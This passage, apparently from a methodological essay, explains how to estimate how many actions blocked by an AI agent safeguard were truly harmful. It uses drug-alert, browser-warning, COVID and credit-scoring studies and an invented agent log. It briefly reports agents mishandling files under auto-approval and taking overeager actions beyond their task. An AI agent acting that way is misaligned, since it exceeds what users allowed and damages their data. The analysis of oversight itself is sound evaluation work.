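*Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (2003) covers 3,481 alerts at five practices. Doctors overrode 91.2% of the allergy alerts and 89.4% of the alerts about serious drug interactions. The researchers reviewed the records for a random sample of alerts and found three adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) among the 122 that doctors overrode and none among the 67 that they heeded.

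The difference could easily be due to chance. Even in a larger sample, it wouldn't measure the benefit of the alerts, because the 67 patients never got the drug.

Prior experience strongly influenced these decisions. The odds of an override were almost 18 times as high for a renewal as for a new prescription. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) found the same pattern in 233,537 alerts from 2,872 clinicians. The odds that a clinician accepted an interaction alert were 3% as high if the patient had taken the drug before as if they had not. The severity of the alert mattered much less. Clinicians accepted 10.4% of the most serious interaction alerts and about 7% of the others.

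A patient who has tolerated a drug combination for a year is probably safer than one starting it today, so overrides for patients already taking the combination are likely to be the safer cases. An agent log should likewise record whether the same command has run before on the same system.

Other researchers have asked experts whether overrides were justified. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 providers with the highest override rates in a set of primary care practices. Reviewers judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68%) appropriate. Frequent overriding is therefore not necessarily careless, but nearly a third of these decisions were poor. The sample includes no providers who seldom override, so it can't show whether frequent overriders make worse decisions.

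Wong and colleagues reviewed more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a US government summary of the work, the vast majority of the overrides were clinically appropriate and harmless. The researchers identified seven adverse drug events, which were more likely after inappropriate overrides. Expert judgment of an override therefore carries some information about harm. A company could likewise have reviewers judge whether users' overrides of blocked agent actions were appropriate, without telling the reviewers the outcomes.

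The low harm rates among doctors' overrides don't carry over to agents. Doctors are trained and can watch the patient afterward, whereas a deleted database gives no early symptoms. Selection is also a bigger problem for agents. When doctors override nine alerts in ten, the harm rate among overridden alerts can differ only a little from the rate among all alerts. In the example log, users override only two blocks in ten, so the difference could be much larger.

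### Browser warnings

Web browsers show a full-page warning before a site that may be dangerous, and users can often click through it. Akhawe and Felt counted 25.4 million of these warnings in Chrome and Firefox in 2013. Users clicked through 7.2% of Firefox's malware warnings and 23.2% of Chrome's. When the warning said the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, they clicked through 33.0% of the time in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

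Users clicked through malware warnings, which were almost always correct, less often than identity warnings, which were often false alarms caused by a badly configured site. But override rates for similar identity warnings differed greatly between two browsers, which shows that the rate also depends on design and on who uses the product. A high override rate therefore doesn't by itself mean that a safeguard blocks too much.

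The speed of users' decisions again suggests inattention. Of the Chrome users who clicked through an identity warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left took up to 3.5 seconds. Users also clicked through warnings about the most common type of error fastest and most often, which Akhawe and Felt consider consistent with warning fatigue.

*Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) showed that what reassures users about a site can mislead them. Across nearly 3.9 million Chrome malware warnings, users ignored 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about sites they had not. Respondents to an accompanying survey thought that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. But attackers can compromise a reputable site after a user's last visit.

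Familiarity reassured both doctors and browser users, but it was good evidence only for the doctors. For an agent, "this script worked yesterday" is good evidence if the script and its target are unchanged. It is much weaker evidence if someone has since edited the script or the target is now a live system. The browser studies counted clicks, not infections, so we can't use them to estimate how often overridden warnings led to harm.

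### A decision is not an outcome

A separate error is to use the person's decision as the label, counting every approved action as safe and every denied one as dangerous. In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode blocked 937 of the planted commands, all of them dangerous by design, and the testers had approved 800 of those. An analyst who used the testers' decisions as labels would wrongly count 800 of the blocks as false alarms and only 137 as correct, a precision of 15%.

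Developers measure safeguards against users' decisions. Trębacz and colleagues ran Auto-review on requests that users inside OpenAI had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. They present this as a measure of how seldom the reviewer would interrupt work that users allow, and it is a fair one. It doesn't show that the other 0.9% were errors because, as they note, users approve commands they don't fully understand, out of fatigue or lack of expertise.

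Approved actions also do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often approved actions cause harm.

Denials mislead in the other direction. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, found that they consider whether an action fits the task they have in mind, as well as what could go wrong and whether they could undo it. A user may therefore stop an agent from tidying a neighboring file even though the change would have done no harm. Test sets built from employees' denials, like Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, may include harmless actions for the same reason.

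In Ting Yan's study, the participants who decided on every action denied about 22 actions that the task required, 13% of all their denials. About 21% of the actions they approved went beyond the task. Some of those approvals may have been sincere, since a person may want $12 travel insurance that they never asked the assistant to buy. Yan therefore scores task authorization and personal preference separately.

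A denial is even weaker evidence of danger in ordinary use, because dangerous actions are rare there. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous action, users stop 13.6% of those, and they reject 3% of all prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, they reject 3,000, of which about 14 are dangerous. They approve 97,000, of which about 86 are dangerous. A denied action is then about five times as likely to be dangerous as an approved one, but more than 99% of denied actions are safe, and most dangerous actions are labeled "approved".

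## Bounding block precision when no estimate can be trusted

Some blocked actions have no comparable executed ones, and for others the estimate rests on an assumption that the analyst can't confirm from the log. In these cases, the analyst can report bounds instead of a single number. This approach, called partial identification, starts with no assumptions and adds them one at a time, so a reader who rejects one can use the wider range calculated before it was added.

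In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) consider it misguided to report single estimates that depend on poorly justified assumptions. They add that repeating the calculation under several strong assumptions doesn't help if none of them is realistic.

### Narrowing the range step by step

In the invented example log, the range narrows as follows:

| What the analyst adds | Harmful actions among the 1,000 blocked | Block precision |
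|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1,000 | 0–100% |
| Replay results for 600 actions | 240 to 640 | 24–64% |
| The other 400 are at least as risky as comparable executed actions | 260 to 640 | 26–64% |
| Their odds of harm are at most 10 times as high | 260 to 378 | 26–38% |

If no harm follows a block, the middle column is also the range for prevented harm. If 44 harms follow, as assumed earlier, both ends fall by 44, and the last range becomes 216 to 334.

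The first row shows the worst-case bounds that the economist Charles Manski introduced for missing outcomes in 1989. They come from splitting a rate into two parts:

overall rate = share observed × observed rate + share missing × unknown rate

The harm rate among blocked actions could be anything from 0 to 1, so the range for the overall harm rate is as wide as the share of actions with missing outcomes. In the example log of 100,000 actions, that share is 1%, so between 198 and 1,198 actions (0.2% to 1.2%) would have caused harm if all had run. But block precision concerns only the blocked actions, whose outcomes are all missing, so its range is 0 to 100%. In April 2020 Manski and Molinari faced a similar problem with COVID-19. Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, so even with perfect tests, the worst-case range for the infection rate was 99.5 percentage points wide.

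Replay found 240 harmful actions and 360 harmless ones, which raises the lowest possible total to 240 and lowers the highest to 640.

The minimum in the third row holds if blocked actions are at least as risky as comparable executed ones. In the positivity check, the harm rates of comparable executed actions implied that about 15 of 320 open actions were harmful, or roughly 5%. The other 80 open actions, the uploads of secrets, have no executed counterparts, so applying the 5% to them requires assuming that they are at least as risky as the 320. The minimum is then 240 + 400 × 5% = 260.

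The last row limits how much riskier the open actions can be. A 5% harm rate means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. The calculation is:

- highest odds: 10 × 0.053 = 0.53
- highest harm rate: 0.53 ÷ 1.53 = 34.5%
- highest total: 240 + 400 × 34.5% = 378

The number 10 is called the odds ratio, and the log doesn't determine it. The analyst should therefore show what happens at other values:

| Highest odds ratio allowed | Highest number of harmful actions |
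|---|---|
| 1 | 260 |
| 2 | 278 |
| 5 | 323 |
| 10 | 378 |
| 20 | 445 |
| 100 | 576 |

Anyone who believes that at least half of all blocks were justified has to believe in an odds ratio of about 35 or more. For half to be justified, 260 of the 400 open actions would have to be harmful. That is 65%, or odds of 1.86, which is about 35 times 0.053.

### Arguing for a limit on the odds ratio

*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) used an odds ratio to describe how strongly COVID-19 testing targeted infected people. The ratio is the odds of being tested if infected, divided by the odds of being tested if uninfected. It also equals the odds of being infected if tested, divided by the odds of being infected if untested.

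For a safeguard, the odds ratio measures how well the approver distinguishes harmful from harmless actions that look identical in the log. For example, the approver blocked 110 of the uploads without secrets and let 330 run. An odds ratio of 10 would mean that it stopped 72% of the harmful ones and 21% of the harmless ones. At a ratio of 35, the figures would be 85% and 14%. The approver would have to do this using only facts that the log lacks.

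Stoye notes that this kind of limit fits into a logit model, a standard model of yes-or-no decisions, with the true outcome as a hidden feature alongside the logged ones. An analyst can therefore judge a proposed limit by how much the logged features matter, for example by leaving one out and seeing how far the estimate moves. The earlier group-rate estimate put the harm rate among all blocked actions at 4.1% when it distinguished file deletions from other actions and 0.2% when it did not, so the odds differed by a factor of about 21. If the kind of action is the most informative feature in the log, choosing a limit of 10 means assuming that the unlogged facts matter considerably less.

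Replayed actions allow a more direct check. Based on the group rates, about 40 of the 600 would be harmful, but 240 were harmful when replayed, which gives an odds ratio of about 9. If all 240 were file deletions, the ratio for deletions alone would be 13.5. The unresolved actions, mostly emails, payments and uploads, could also differ from those resolved by replay.

Published tests give some idea of which odds ratios are realistic. When Ji and colleagues had agents cancel jobs, auto mode blocked 47% of unauthorized actions and 11% of authorized ones, for an odds ratio of about 7. Over all four kinds of request, the ratio was about 1. Their labels recorded authorization, not harm, and human approvers may have much more information than a classifier. In the earlier invented example of 100 database deletions, the odds ratio was 209 because the approvers knew which databases were live, which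 the log didn't record.

A limit of 10 is therefore defensible only if the log records the facts approvers mostly rely on. An analyst who isn't sure of that could use 20 and report a maximum of 445.

### The same assumptions in infection data

Manski and Molinari also assumed that the infection rate was at least as high among tested people as among untested people, which was probably true because doctors mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts. The rate among tested people was therefore a maximum for the rate among untested people. For April 6, 2020, they put the overall infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7% in Illinois, between 0.8% and 64.5% in New York, and between 0.3% and 51.0% in Italy. In a log of blocked actions, the riskier group is the one whose outcomes are not observed, so the same kind of assumption gives a minimum for the harm rate among blocked actions.

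The maximums are high partly because of another assumption, that 10–40% of negative test results were wrong. Stoye points out that the maximum could then never fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative. When Stoye instead assumed that tests detected 70–95% of infections, the maximum for Illinois on the same date was 27.9%.

An analyst can check whether an assumption is inflating the bounds by calculating them for an imaginary log in which no executed action caused known harm. If the result is still high, the assumption is producing it. For example, allowing that 5% of apparently harmless executed actions did undiscovered damage would permit a 5% harm rate even for this log.

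Assuming a minimum odds ratio narrows Stoye's range further. For Italy on April 24, assuming only the direction of selection gave a maximum infection rate of 16.9%. The maximum fell to 9.4% if the odds ratio was at least 2, and to 5.1% if it was at least 5. Assuming the ratio was at most 10 raised the minimum infection rate from 0.34% to 3.25%. The range therefore depends heavily on which limits a reader accepts.

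### Bounds from several approvers or a second opinion

Differences between approvers narrow the range without any limit on unlogged facts, as long as actions reach the approvers at random. For each approver:

harms recorded ÷ all actions reviewed ≤ true harm rate ≤ (harms recorded + blocks) ÷ all actions reviewed

The true rate must lie inside all of these ranges. In the example log, the strict approvers' range is 0.08% to 1.48% and the lenient approvers' is 0.32% to 0.92%. The overlap is 0.32% to 0.92%, which gives the range of 120 to 720 harmful blocked actions found earlier.

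That range is wider than the 240 to 640 from replay, but combining the two kinds of evidence can give a narrower range than either alone. Suppose replay settled 180 of the lenient approvers' 300 blocks and found 72 of them harmful. Then between 72 and 192 of the 300 were harmful. The total is 120 plus twice that number, so it lies between 264 and 504, ignoring chance variation.

Chen and colleagues extend Manski's bounds to any number of decision-makers and to outcomes with more than two categories. When the data give only a range, they train the classifier to do well in the worst case.

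A second opinion can also help if it covers every action. Suppose a reviewer's judgment matches the outcome for 97% of executed actions, and the reviewer considers 30% of the open actions harmful. If the reviewer is equally accurate on the open actions, the true harmful share is within 3 percentage points of 30%, or 108 to 132 actions. But 97% is easy to reach on executed actions, because most of them are harmless and look harmless. If accuracy fell to 70% on the open actions, the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

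### Evaluating a credit score when refused applicants may be riskier

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, bring these assumptions into one method. Unobserved confounding means that facts missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome. For each set of recorded features x, they define:

gap(x) = risk of cases without outcomes − risk of cases with outcomes

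Missing at random means that the gap is zero. Worst-case bounds let it take any possible value. The researcher chooses limits in between, which can come from a second outcome that is always recorded, from differences between decision-makers, or from a judgment about how much riskier the unobserved cases could be. The overall risk for cases with features x is then:

risk(x) = observed risk(x) + share without outcomes(x) × gap(x)

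To bound an algorithm's average error, the researchers set the gap at each x to the limit that makes the error largest, then to the limit that makes it smallest. The share of true defaulters that a score flags is harder to bound, because the missing outcomes affect both the number of defaulters flagged and the total number of defaulters. The researchers use optimization to find the highest and lowest values of that share.

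The method estimates the models of selection and outcomes on one part of the data and the bounds on another. A correction makes the result depend mainly on the product of the two models' errors, so small errors in both have little effect. The method requires overlap, so it can't be used for the uploads of secrets.

Their data example covers 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia from July 2017 to July 2019. The bank funded about a third, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The other applicants had no outcome because either the bank refused them or they turned down its offer. The researchers assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as funded ones with the same features, and then varied the maximum allowed ratio between the two risks.

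The credit score had a ranking accuracy of 0.637 with a ratio of 1. If the ratio could be as high as 1.5, the accuracy could be between 0.575 and 0.705. The score's mean squared error was 0.143 among funded applications, but could be between 0.138 and 0.182 among all applications if the ratio could be as high as 2.

The researchers also tested whether the score was less accurate for people with lower incomes. Assuming unfunded applicants were as likely to default as similar funded ones (a ratio of 1), its mean squared error was 0.169 for people below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The difference could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default. That is fairly plausible, because rejected applicants in the lending data from Monedo were about twice as likely to default as accepted ones, although that figure doesn't adjust for applicants'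 features.

The choice of limit also affects individual applicants. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, switching from an ordinary score to a cautious one that allowed a ratio of up to 2 would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

Rambachan and colleagues limit the risk ratio rather than the odds ratio. The difference is small only when outcomes are rare. With a base rate of 5%, a risk ratio of 10 allows a harm rate of up to 50%, while an odds ratio of 10 allows up to 34.5%. With a base rate of 33%, a risk ratio of 10 would set no limit, because it would allow a rate above 100%.

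### Finding a better rule whatever the missing outcomes are

Bounds can also be used to compare two rules. The June 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues studies algorithms that make a yes-or-no decision about people in two groups. An algorithm is on the "frontier" if no other algorithm is more accurate for one group, or treats the groups more equally, without doing worse on another of these measures. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) developed tests for this when every outcome is known. The newer paper allows for missing outcomes.

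Its result for an unrestricted selection process requires that outcomes are yes or no, accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness means treating the same share of each group. Every kind of case must also include people from both groups and some observed outcomes of each type.

Liu and colleagues prove that an existing rule can be tested by filling in the missing outcomes in just one way, which is to assume that the rule was right about every case with a missing outcome. This assumption makes the rule as hard to beat as possible. If another rule is still more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, then at least one alternative is better than the existing rule for every possible set of missing outcomes. Liu and colleagues also calculate the largest improvement that any alternative can guarantee.

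An invented example with one group shows why this works. A company is reviewing a rule that would block all 1,000 uploads of a certain kind. In the past, approvers let 900 of them run, 10 of which caused harm, and blocked the other 100. The rule does best if all 100 were harmful. Even then, it would needlessly block 890 harmless uploads, while allowing everything would let 110 harmful ones run. Allowing everything therefore makes at least 780 fewer mistakes, and more if some of the 100 were harmless.

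This comparison treats a missed harm and a needless block as equally bad. If a missed harm is more than about eight times as bad as a needless block, the rule could still be the better choice.

The paper has no data example. Liu and colleagues are still developing the software, applications, and a test that accounts for sampling error when the selection process is unrestricted.

### Common mistakes with bounds

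Treating the midpoint of a range as an estimate is a mistake, because nothing in the bounds makes values in the middle more likely than values near the ends. The midpoints of the four ranges for the example log are 500, 440, 450 and 319. Raising the odds-ratio limit from 10 to 20 moves the last one to about 353, although the log is the same.

Another mistake is to choose the limit after seeing the result. A team can then find reasons for a limit of 10 if it wants to show that most blocks are needless, or 40 if it wants to defend the safeguard. Writing down the limit and the argument for it before the calculation prevents this. Publishing the value at which the conclusion changes, such as the 35 above, lets readers apply their own judgment.

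Analysts also forget that the ends of a range can be estimates. Manski and Molinari give no margin of error because they had complete counts of tests for each place and were interested only in those places. A company could also omit one if it were only describing its 600 replay results. But it uses the 5% rate from executed actions to judge the risk of other actions, so chance variation in that rate matters.

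The standard remedy, from Imbens and Manski (2004), widens the range at both ends. The true value can be near at most one end of a wide range, so only an error at that end can exclude it. Stoye explains that the calculation then practically amounts to using a one-sided confidence limit at each end. The adjustment made almost no difference in Stoye's data because the samples were very large.

Sampling noise matters a great deal in the example log, because two-thirds of the about 15 harmful actions behind the 5% rate are estimated from one bad payment out of three. The one-sided 95% limits for the harm rate of such payments are 2% and 86%. With these limits, the range widens from 260–378 to about 246–445, ignoring the smaller noise in the other kinds of action.

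### One possible catastrophe

Counting harms gives a deleted test file the same weight as a leaked master password. An analyst can instead weight each harm by its severity, but the resulting range may depend almost entirely on one action.

If a typical harm in the example log costs $2,000, the range of 260 to 378 harmful actions becomes $520,000 to $756,000. Suppose that one of the 80 blocked uploads of secrets contained a password to the customer database, and that leaking it would have cost $10 million. The minimum is still $520,000, because the upload may have been harmless. The maximum rises to about $10.75 million, and that one action accounts for 93% of it.

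A tighter limit on the odds ratio barely helps, because it restricts the harm rate among the 400 open actions as a group but still allows any particular one of them to be harmful. Lowering the limit from 10 to 5 removes 55 ordinary harms, or about $109,000, from a maximum of more than $10 million. Finding out whether that one password worked would help far more.

The company should therefore report the possible catastrophe separately and exclude it from the range for ordinary harms. Averaging its cost over all blocks would give $10,000 per block, which would not be an accurate estimate for any of them.

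### When a range is enough to decide

A wide range can settle a yes-or-no decision if the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point. Managers often face such decisions, so the usual objection that bounds are too wide to act on does not always hold. A range such as "between 240 and 640" may still not satisfy a manager who asks how much harm a safeguard prevented.

Suppose a false block costs $100 in lost work and a harm costs $2,000. The replay results and the 44 harms after blocks are enough to show that the safeguard prevented at least 240 − 44 = 196 harms, worth $392,000. In that case it made 760 false blocks, which cost $76,000. The blocks were worthwhile even at the bottom of the range, and would be unless a false block cost more than about $516. The company can decide this without choosing an odds ratio.

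Early in the pandemic, bounds were similarly useful for checking speculation that COVID-19 was about as deadly as flu. For Italy on April 24, 2020, Manski and Molinari's assumptions implied that at least 0.10% of infected people had died, which was close to the flu-like figures in circulation. Stoye's assumptions gave a minimum of 0.26%, enough to cast strong doubt on the comparison, even though the infection rate could have been anywhere from 0.3% to 16.9%.

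The company may also want to know which kinds of action to stop blocking. If we ignore harm after a block, blocking is worthwhile when:

harm rate > cost of a false block ÷ (cost of a false block + cost of a harm)

With the costs above, the break-even rate is 100 / 2,100, or 4.8%. The next table applies the direction of selection and the odds-ratio limit of 10 to each kind of open action separately. It sets no limits for uploads of secrets, because none ever ran:

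| Kind of action | Blocked | Lowest and highest harm rate | Compared with 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to an outside address | 130 | 0.2–2% | Below |
| Script that calls an outside service | 50 | 2–17% | On both sides |
| Upload to an unfamiliar server, no secrets | 110 | 3–24% | On both sides |
| Payment to a new recipient | 30 | 33–83% | Above |
| Upload of secrets to an outside server | 80 | 0–100% | On both sides |

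The company can stop blocking such emails if it accepts the limit of 10. The conclusion would change only at an odds ratio of about 24, and sampling error doesn't change it, since it raises the highest rate only to about 3%. The case for blocking payments is weaker than it looks, because only three comparable payments ran and the true lowest rate could be 2%.

Rambachan and colleagues describe a rule that compares worst cases, which can be used when the range of possible harm rates doesn't settle whether to block a kind of action. If the company allows a script of this kind, the worst case is a 17% harm rate, with an expected cost of about $340. If it blocks the script, the worst case is a 2% harm rate, which means the block is almost certainly needless and costs about $98. The rule favors blocking these scripts and both kinds of upload.

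This rule is cautious because it assumes the highest possible harm rate, even if that rate is unlikely. When harms are severe, the rule can keep a block in place mainly because nobody has collected evidence about it.

Collecting more evidence may then be the better choice. Manski and Molinari recommended random testing for the same reason. In the example log, the limits for each kind of action, together with the replay results, put the total number of harmful actions between about 255 and 382. Uploads of secrets account for 80 of the difference of 127, so the company should start by checking whether the passwords in those files still work.
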